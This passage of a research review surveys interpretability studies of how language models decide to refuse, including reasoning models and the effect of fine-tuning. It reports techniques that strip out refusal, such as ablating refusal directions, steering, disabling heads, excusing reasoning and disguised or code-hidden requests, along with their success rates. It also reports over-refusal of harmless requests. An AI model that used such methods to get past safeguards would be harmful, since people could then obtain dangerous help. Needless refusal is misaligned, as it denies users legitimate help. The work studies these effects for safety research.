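The negative weight was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refuse-and-redirect feature had almost no interaction with the correct-answer features. It therefore seems to target whichever answer the model represents as more harmful, rather than correct answers as such.

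For example, suppose the normal interaction gives the right answer a score of 3 and the wrong answer a score of 1. The harm-detection activity is 2 on the right answer and 0.5 on the wrong one, and the weight between harm detection and the refusal feature is −1.5. When the refusal feature has an activity of 1, the right answer's score falls to 3 − 3 = 0 and the wrong answer's falls to 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The table compares the share of attention the right answer would receive in this example with Claude's actual accuracy.

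| Condition | Right answer's score | Wrong answer's score | Attention to right answer | Claude's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful intent | 3 | 1 | 88% | 100% |
| Harmful intent | 0 | 0.25 | 44% | 48.1% |
| Suppress refusal feature | 3 | 1 | 88% | 93% |
| Suppress harm feature on right answer | 3 | 0.25 | 94% | Not consistently restored |
| Raise harm feature on wrong answer to 3 | 0 | −3.5 | 97% | 81% |

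Suppressing the one refusal feature restored most of the lost accuracy. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads had the same result. This is good evidence that the feature blocks the answer through attention, because the narrower intervention left the feature's other effects in place. Making the wrong answer seem more harmful also helped, as expected if the feature works this way, but it required changes at more layers, and at earlier ones.

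Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the right answer did not work consistently, though it should have. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model may assess harm with many features across many layers, so when one is suppressed, the others still lower the attention score. The refuse-and-redirect feature seems more concentrated, since suppressing it at a single layer was enough. Part of the harm signal may also lie in the part of the model's state that the features don't capture. The researchers found that this unexplained part interacts with the refusal feature but had not worked out how.

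The many-to-few arrangement resembles the one in the attribution graphs and could explain why reversing the most active feature in Gemma-3-1B did not reduce refusals.

The mechanism may extend beyond multiple-choice questions. The researchers found that the refuse-and-redirect feature also interacts negatively with a feature for users listing medical symptoms. When people ask for a diagnosis, Claude typically sends them to a doctor and does not attend to the symptoms by default. They found a similar pattern when a user asked for help with a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one.

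In these cases, the refusal feature is already active when it interacts with the harm features, and together they keep information out of the reply. The study does not trace what activated the refusal feature, so it does not explain how recognising harm starts a refusal. Anthropic asks readers to treat the findings like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

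## Where reasoning models decide to refuse

An ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse by the time it writes its first word. A reasoning model first works through the request in a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, and then writes its answer. The trace often opens with a word like "Okay" whether or not the model goes on to refuse, so the decision could come before the trace, during it or at its end.

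A request can also lead to refusal through the reasoning trace. If the model writes that a request is dangerous, those words become input to everything it writes afterwards. The model picks each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different traces. Researchers can cut, swap or repeat text in the trace without directly intervening on the model's internal states. It is harder to change the internal states without changing the text, because an ablation applied throughout the trace also changes what the model writes.

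### Fixing the trace

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, used this randomness to measure how much the reasoning trace affects whether a model refuses. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, they had a model write five traces and then five answers from each trace. A language model scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Answers that share a trace should agree if the trace settles the outcome, and should vary as much as answers from different traces if it has no influence.

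The experiments covered four open models. Three are distilled, meaning their developers trained them to imitate a larger "teacher" model. Two of these have the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, with reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about written safety rules in its trace. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of the scores, averaged over prompts.

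| Model | Average score | Spread over all answers | Spread within one trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace removed about half of the spread in the two DeepSeek models, 38% in Qwen3-8B and 93% in GPT-OSS-20B.

These averages can exaggerate the trace's influence. Suppose that 24 of a prompt's 25 answers score 0 and one scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.196 over all 25 answers, but within traces it averages 0.08, because it is 0.4 for the trace with that one answer and 0 for the other four. This is a 59% drop, even though a single stray answer is no evidence that the trace matters. This effect might explain much of the drop in Qwen3-8B, but it is too small to explain the drop in GPT-OSS-20B.

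Individual prompts give clearer evidence that the trace can determine the outcome when the prompt does not. For one prompt, the researchers sampled ten answers from each of five R1-Distill-Llama-8B traces. The ten answers from each trace all agreed, but the average scores for the five traces were 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Some prompts gave similar results with GPT-OSS-20B.

### The opening sentence

To find where in the reasoning trace a model decides whether to refuse, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept the first sentence of a trace and had the model write the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because the outcome depended on the trace. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the spread of outcomes fell sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it narrowed gradually over the whole trace.

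The researchers then tested opening sentences on their own, sampling 15 completions for each. For one request about identity theft, the Llama model had written five openings that started with the same two words and meant nearly the same thing. Two that described someone else asking the question led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.07, while two others that treated the question as something the writer wanted to work out led to 0.87 and 0.98.

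The two kinds of opening differ much as a harmful request differs from a harmful topic. One mentions someone asking, which keeps the request in the text, while the other turns the request into a topic to explore. The study did not measure whether they activate harmful-request features differently.

The same sentences had broadly similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The openings about someone asking led to scores of 0.13 and 0.15, and the two exploratory openings led to scores of 1.00. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited these associations from DeepSeek-R1. But they tested neither DeepSeek-R1 nor a model with a different teacher, so the sentences might work the same way in any reasoning model. The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B is also uncertain evidence about distillation, because that model differs in size as well as training.

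### Signs of an earlier decision

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, argue that the reasoning trace contributes much less to the decision to refuse. They trained probes on the internal states of four reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, at the first token of the trace. The probes predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with scores of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The first word of the trace had almost no predictive value on its own.

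They also cut traces off at a fifth of their length and sampled eight final answers from each shortened trace. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, they measured disagreement as:

disagreement = 4q(1 − q)

This measure is 1 when half the answers are refusals and 0 when all eight answers agree. It averaged below 0.2 in every model. Each model had the same majority outcome with and without thinking on 70% to 97% of prompts. Thinking did not make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

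The text can also give a false impression of deliberation. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Most of these switches (71% to 92%) had no statistically significant effect on the final answer, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of sampled answers already had the same outcome, refusal or compliance.

These results are compatible with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues, because a probe can do well across thousands of prompts if most of them have a clear outcome, even if the outcome of the rest depends on the trace. The state at the first token depends only on the prompt and that token, so two traces that answer the same prompt and begin with "Okay" start from identical states. If one ends in refusal and the other in compliance, the cause must come later. The low disagreement after a fifth of the trace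 shows only that answers from the same shortened trace agree with each other. The full trace might have led to a different answer.

### Following the refusal signal

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to each token of the reasoning trace. In models that often gave harmful answers, including the R1-distilled ones, the probe's refusal score rose, stayed high and then dropped abruptly at the fixed tokens that close the trace. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

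They attributed the drop to a small share of attention heads that suppress refusal at those closing tokens. On JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the two smaller R1-distilled models gave harmful answers about 32% of the time. Disabling the strongest 3% of these heads reduced the rate to below 10%.

The probe's high score during the reasoning trace may not reflect an intention to refuse. The probe was trained on harmful requests that were refused and ordinary conversations that were answered, so it could be detecting harmfulness, which Zhao and colleagues found models represent separately from refusal. The experiment that disabled attention heads is better evidence because it changed the replies. Yin and colleagues caution that disabling heads can damage other abilities and that the model may partly compensate for the missing heads.

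Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, locate the loss of the refusal signal at the start of the reasoning trace. They compared R1-distilled models with ordinary chat models from the same families, measuring both along refusal directions derived from the chat models. The two groups' readings were partly aligned while the models processed a harmful prompt, but the reasoning models' readings fell sharply at the first generated token. Forcing the trace to begin with a single safety-related word cut the rate of harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B Qwen-based one.

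The comparison is flawed, though, because an ordinary model's first token begins a refusal, while a reasoning model's first token begins a trace. Most of the traces opened with words such as "Okay" or "Alright" even when the model eventually refused, so a drop at that token cannot by itself be a decision to comply. The forced openings do show that the start of the trace influences the outcome, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found. But they may not improve the model's judgement, since a longer safety phrase raised the Llama-based model's over-refusal on XSTest from 5.2% to 22.4%.

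The two studies differ on where the signal disappears partly because they measured different things. Yin and colleagues read the last layer with a trained probe, whereas Yang, Yu and colleagues averaged readings over all layers.

### Ablation across a chain of thought

Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested whether removing one direction prevents refusal, as it does in ordinary chat models. They computed two directions for each model from the difference between refused and answered prompts. One came from the template tokens between the prompt and the trace, and the other from all the tokens of the trace. They removed each direction at every layer and token while the models responded to 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse. The table gives the average compliance scores, with unfinished traces counted as 0.

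| Model | Prompt direction removed | Trace direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.294 | 0.888 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.819 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.604 | 0.498 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.562 | 0.519 |

The effect looks more complete on the full test set of 487 prompts. Removing the trace direction lowered the share of refused prompts from 93.4% to 3.5% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 60.0% to 7.5% in Qwen3-8B. But a prompt counted as refused only if its average score was below 0.4, so a model could refuse a prompt half the time without it counting as refused. Qwen3-8B seems to have done this on the 24 harder prompts. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.476, close to the maximum of 0.5, so most answers scored near 0 or near 1.

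Damage to the model explains part of the shortfall in GPT-OSS-20B. After the researchers removed the prompt direction, 39.9% of the model's traces never finished, and some turned into loops or gibberish. Nearly all the answers it completed scored highly. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* reports a similar problem in the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Steering along the refusal direction left that model deliberating endlessly, even though the refusal direction separated its examples best of the three directions in the study.

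Removing the trace direction also lowered scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning tests, typically by 5% to 30% in relative terms, whereas most of the chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested kept their scores. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models.

Two other causes are plausible. Traces that end in refusal also differ in other ways from traces that end in an answer. For example, only the latter plan a solution, so the direction may include some of that planning. Small disturbances are also more likely to cause a failure in a long trace. If an ablation derails one sentence in 1,000, a one-sentence answer fails 0.1% of the time and a 200-sentence solution fails 18% of the time.

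The difficulty may not be specific to refusal. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a direction that controlled cognitive biases in an ordinary chat model did not transfer cleanly to its reasoning-distilled counterpart.

### Why one direction is not enough

Researchers may have measured the direction in the wrong place. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the trace direction worked far better than the prompt direction, and the two directions generally had low cosine similarity in all four models. Averaging over the whole trace could also blur a signal that matters at only a few tokens. But neither direction worked reliably in Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-20B, so choosing the better one would not be enough.

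Part of the decision may instead be in the written reasoning trace, where ablation cannot directly remove it. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Single Direction*, using 100 harmful requests that R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally refused. They steered the model away from refusal and varied what happened to the trace. The figures are for the layers where steering worked best.

| Trace | Steered while answering | Complied |
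|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

Steering with the original trace worked on 39 requests, and rewriting the trace without steering worked on 48. Combining them worked on 94. Even if the two methods alone worked on entirely different requests, they would account for only 87, so at least seven requests required both. This is good evidence that the text of the trace and the model's internal state each support refusal, at least in this model.

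The rise from 39% to 70% is harder to interpret. Yang, Meier and colleagues argue that the original trace counteracts the steering, but they report no test with both the trace and the steering removed, so the model may just refuse less when it cannot think first. Yin and colleagues found the opposite in R1-distilled models, which refused more often when the researchers cut the trace short. The choice of requests may explain the difference, since a trace could reinforce either refusal or compliance. All the requests in the steering experiment had traces that ended in refusal, whereas many in the other study had traces that led to compliance.

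The model might also decide again at several points, so that blocking one decision leaves later chances to refuse. The drop at the closing tokens fits this account, since it suggests that the end of the trace can overturn what came before. Reblitz-Richardson showed that inserted reasoning can reverse the outcome in GPT-OSS-20B. Reasoning that described a request as harmful made the model refuse all seven harmless requests. Reasoning that excused the request made it answer six of ten harmful requests it had refused, and five of the same ten in a repeat. These samples are small, and the result would also follow if the decision were spread across the text without distinct moments of choice.

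GPT-OSS-20B's answers to the same completed trace almost never differed, so in normal use it seldom seems to reverse itself at random after the trace ends. The R1-distilled models' answers varied more, although some of that variation may reflect how detailed the answers were rather than whether the model refused. Researchers could test whether a model decides repeatedly or makes a single decision spread over the text by keeping the trace fixed and removing the refusal direction only from the trace's closing tokens onwards.

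## How training links harm concepts to refusal

Developers train a chat model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then teaches it to act as an assistant and to refuse certain requests. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then links these concepts so that they activate general "harmful request" features, which trigger a refusal.

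They based this hypothesis on two observations. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for particular harms respond mostly to ordinary text, while the general features respond mostly to requests in a dialogue. The researchers also trained dictionaries (the sets of features that a tool such as a transcoder learns) only on pretraining data, and found very few refusal features in them.

The first observation shows what the features respond to in the finished model, but not when they formed. Pretraining text includes conversations in which people decline requests, so a base model might already have a rough "harmful request" feature. Researchers would have to compare the model before and after fine-tuning to find out.

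Another case in the same study shows that training can link an existing concept to the dialogue format. A model first learned from fictional documents about the biases of reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit some of those biases. After this, a feature for the biases was active on all 100 short dialogues tested, but on only one of the same texts without the dialogue format. The model was specially trained, and the case did not involve refusal.

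### Missing refusal features

Some dictionaries contain few refusal features, possibly because of the text used to train them. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, using general text for one and real chatbot conversations for the other. One feature from the conversation dictionary reproduced the refusal direction about as well as 32 features from the general one.

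The chat model had already learned to refuse, so the signal was present, but the general dictionary missed it. According to the researchers, harmful instructions are rare in general text, so a dictionary of limited size is unlikely to include a feature for them. The general dictionary did contain a broader feature for references to harm, and this feature was often active on the dangerous words themselves.

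A dictionary trained on the base model's states on conversations reproduced the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's states on general text. For this task, the choice of text mattered more than whether the model had been fine-tuned. The study covered one very small model, but its result weakens the inference that pretraining didn't teach a concept because a dictionary has no feature for it.

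Another kind of evidence supports the idea that models learn to recognise harm during pretraining. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned base models on responses without the instructions they answered. The models could still recognise and reject unsafe requests, although their fine-tuning had never paired a request with a refusal. However, refusals often name what they decline, so the models may have learned something from the responses about which topics to refuse.

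The idea also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning a chat model to comply with harmful requests hardly changes its harm signal.

### Refusal in base models

Some base models already refuse harmful requests, so the hypothesis is too simple. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane et al., 2024) tested 100 harmful instructions on three base models that are now old: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions, and the corresponding chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless instructions, so the base models were not refusing at random.

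The researchers then computed refusal directions from the base and fine-tuned versions of each model. Adding either direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. In the base versions of Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction stopped nearly all refusals. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these two models already had.

The base version of LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the harmful requests, but removing the direction did not stop it from refusing. Its refusals were often short and blunt. Steering it with its own direction often produced what the researchers call "incompetent refusals", which are replies to the effect that the model does not understand or is unable to help. Such replies may not be responses to harm.

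The models may differ because LLaMA 1's training data predates ChatGPT, whereas the other two may have learned from ChatGPT's refusals copied onto the web. Commenters on the post added that the label "base model" can be misleading. For example, Qwen2's developers state that its pretraining data included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, and the commenters suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining data.

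A test described in the comments used Pythia-12B, a base model with publicly documented training data. The model refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when the prompt included an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were again claims of inability. A base model predicts how a text will continue, and one commenter remarked that it would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". The speaker's role can therefore affect refusal even before fine-tuning has trained the model to play it.

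### The same features before and after fine-tuning

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. Reconstruction was only about 7% to 8% worse on the chat versions, even though the two versions often had different features active on the same token. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and does not need to create new ones.

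They tested this for refusal in Gemma-2-2B. For the chat model and the base model separately, they listed the 64 features in the base model's dictionary whose activity rose most from harmless to harmful requests. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined the features on each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible, and used each combination to intervene on the chat model.

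| Features chosen from | Cosine with refusal direction | Safe replies to harmful requests after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Features that existed before fine-tuning can control refusal afterwards, but harmful requests did not activate most of these features in the base model. This fits the idea that fine-tuning connects existing concepts in a new way.

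However, the experiment could not have found new features, because a dictionary trained on the base model contains only the base model's features. A cosine of 0.51 also means that the chat features account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction by squared length (0.51² = 0.26). The rest could include anything that fine-tuning created. Galichin and colleagues cite other studies that trained dictionaries on both versions of a model, or on the difference between them, and found features specific to fine-tuning, including some for apologies.

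The comparison also favours the chat features because the researchers chose them using nearly the same contrast that defines the chat model's refusal direction. They also read the two models at different tokens, using the end of the chat template for the chat model and a plain line break for the other.

Galichin and colleagues describe refusal as absent from base models, which conflicts with the results for the larger Gemma 2 9B. The findings are easier to reconcile if base models can already turn the refusal signal into a refusal, but harmful requests activate that signal weakly or only sometimes. Fine-tuning would then mainly make the activation stronger and more reliable.

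### How much of the weight change matters

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes input. In *Matryoshka Attribution* (September 2026), Arora, Acharya and colleagues measured how much of this change refusal depends on. They compared the base and chat versions of two Llama models and ranked the differences by how much they contributed to refusal.

Most refusals depended on changes to about 1% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B and about 2% in Llama-3.2-1B. The models' other abilities depended mostly on the remaining changes. Without the changes to that 1%, the 8B model's score on school mathematics fell from 81.0% to 79.5%, its instruction-following score fell from 74.7% to 71.7%, and its general knowledge score stayed about the same.

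We would expect fine-tuning to change only a small share of the weights if it connects concepts the model already has, because learning many kinds of harm from scratch would probably change more. But 1% of eight billion weights is still about 80 million numbers, which is enough to store a lot of new information. The share also doesn't show what the changed weights do. They might connect harm features to refusal features, strengthen a refusal mechanism from pretraining, or affect only the last steps before the reply.

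The result shows that these changes are necessary for refusal, but not whether they are sufficient. One could test that by making only these changes to a base model and checking whether it then refuses like the chat model. Arora and colleagues also assume that base models do not refuse, but they ran theirs with a prompt designed to elicit helpful answers, which may have suppressed refusals.

### Training harm and refusal to rise together

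If the link between harm and refusal comes from training, further training should be able to strengthen it. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They measured a harm reading a at the last token of the request and a refusal reading b at the last assistant-start token, both as cosines with the corresponding directions. Training then reduced these penalties, where m is a target value:

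- On a harmful request: max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b)
- On a harmless request: max(0, a) + max(0, b)

Suppose m is 0.5 and a harmful request has a harm reading of 0.6 but a refusal reading of 0.1. The penalty is 0 + 0.4, so training pushes the refusal reading up. If a harmless request has a harm reading of −0.2 and a refusal reading of 0.3, the penalty is 0.3, and training pushes the refusal reading down.

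The researchers applied similar penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply because they had found a harm signal missing from the request could appear while the model was writing a harmful answer. They also trained the models to write explicit refusals and, on harmless requests, to keep their original predictions. After training, the harm and refusal directions were more alike in the trained layers and later ones, while earlier layers changed little.

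The main tests used harmful requests that four methods had disguised or reworded. The table compares the original models with HARC and with ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests and refusals. The researchers measured over-refusal with the prompt collections CoCoNot and XSTest.

| Model | Version | Harmful answers to disguised requests | Harmless refused (XSTest) | Harmless refused (CoCoNot) |
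|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen | Original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced harmful answers on average, but it made both models refuse far more harmless requests. HARC reduced harmful answers further. Compared with the original models, over-refusal fell in three of four comparisons and rose slightly in the other. Average scores on tests of general ability hardly changed. Some of HARC's advantage may come from its requirement to keep the original predictions on harmless requests, which ordinary fine-tuning lacked.

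These results suggest that the natural link between harm and refusal is incomplete, so a fine-tuned model can still represent harm without refusing, as Zhao and colleagues also found. When requests assigned the original Llama model a different persona, its harm reading was high but its refusal reading was low, and it answered them. After HARC, both readings were high.

Rewording, another way to disguise a request, complicates this account. In Llama, reworded requests produced a low harm reading but a high refusal reading, and the model still answered. A refusal signal at the end of the prompt therefore does not always produce a refusal, at least when the harm signal is weak. The measurement came from layer 27 of 32, so the signal measured there may also have come too late to affect the reply much.

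HARC may not have strengthened the link between harm and refusal. Its penalties apply to the harm and refusal readings separately and don't require the harm signal to cause the refusal signal. A model could satisfy them by detecting harm independently in two places. The two directions would still become more alike, because training pushes both readings up on harmful requests and down on harmless ones.

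Requests hidden in computer code were the main exception to the improvement. Harmful answers to them fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen, and the models' internal states for them stayed close to those for harmless requests. Chua and colleagues argue that HARC can only amplify an existing harm signal, and that these requests produced almost none. The formula does not quite support this explanation, because it penalises a harm reading of zero on a harmful request more than a weak positive one. The training data may have contained too few requests of this kind for the models to learn that they were harmful.
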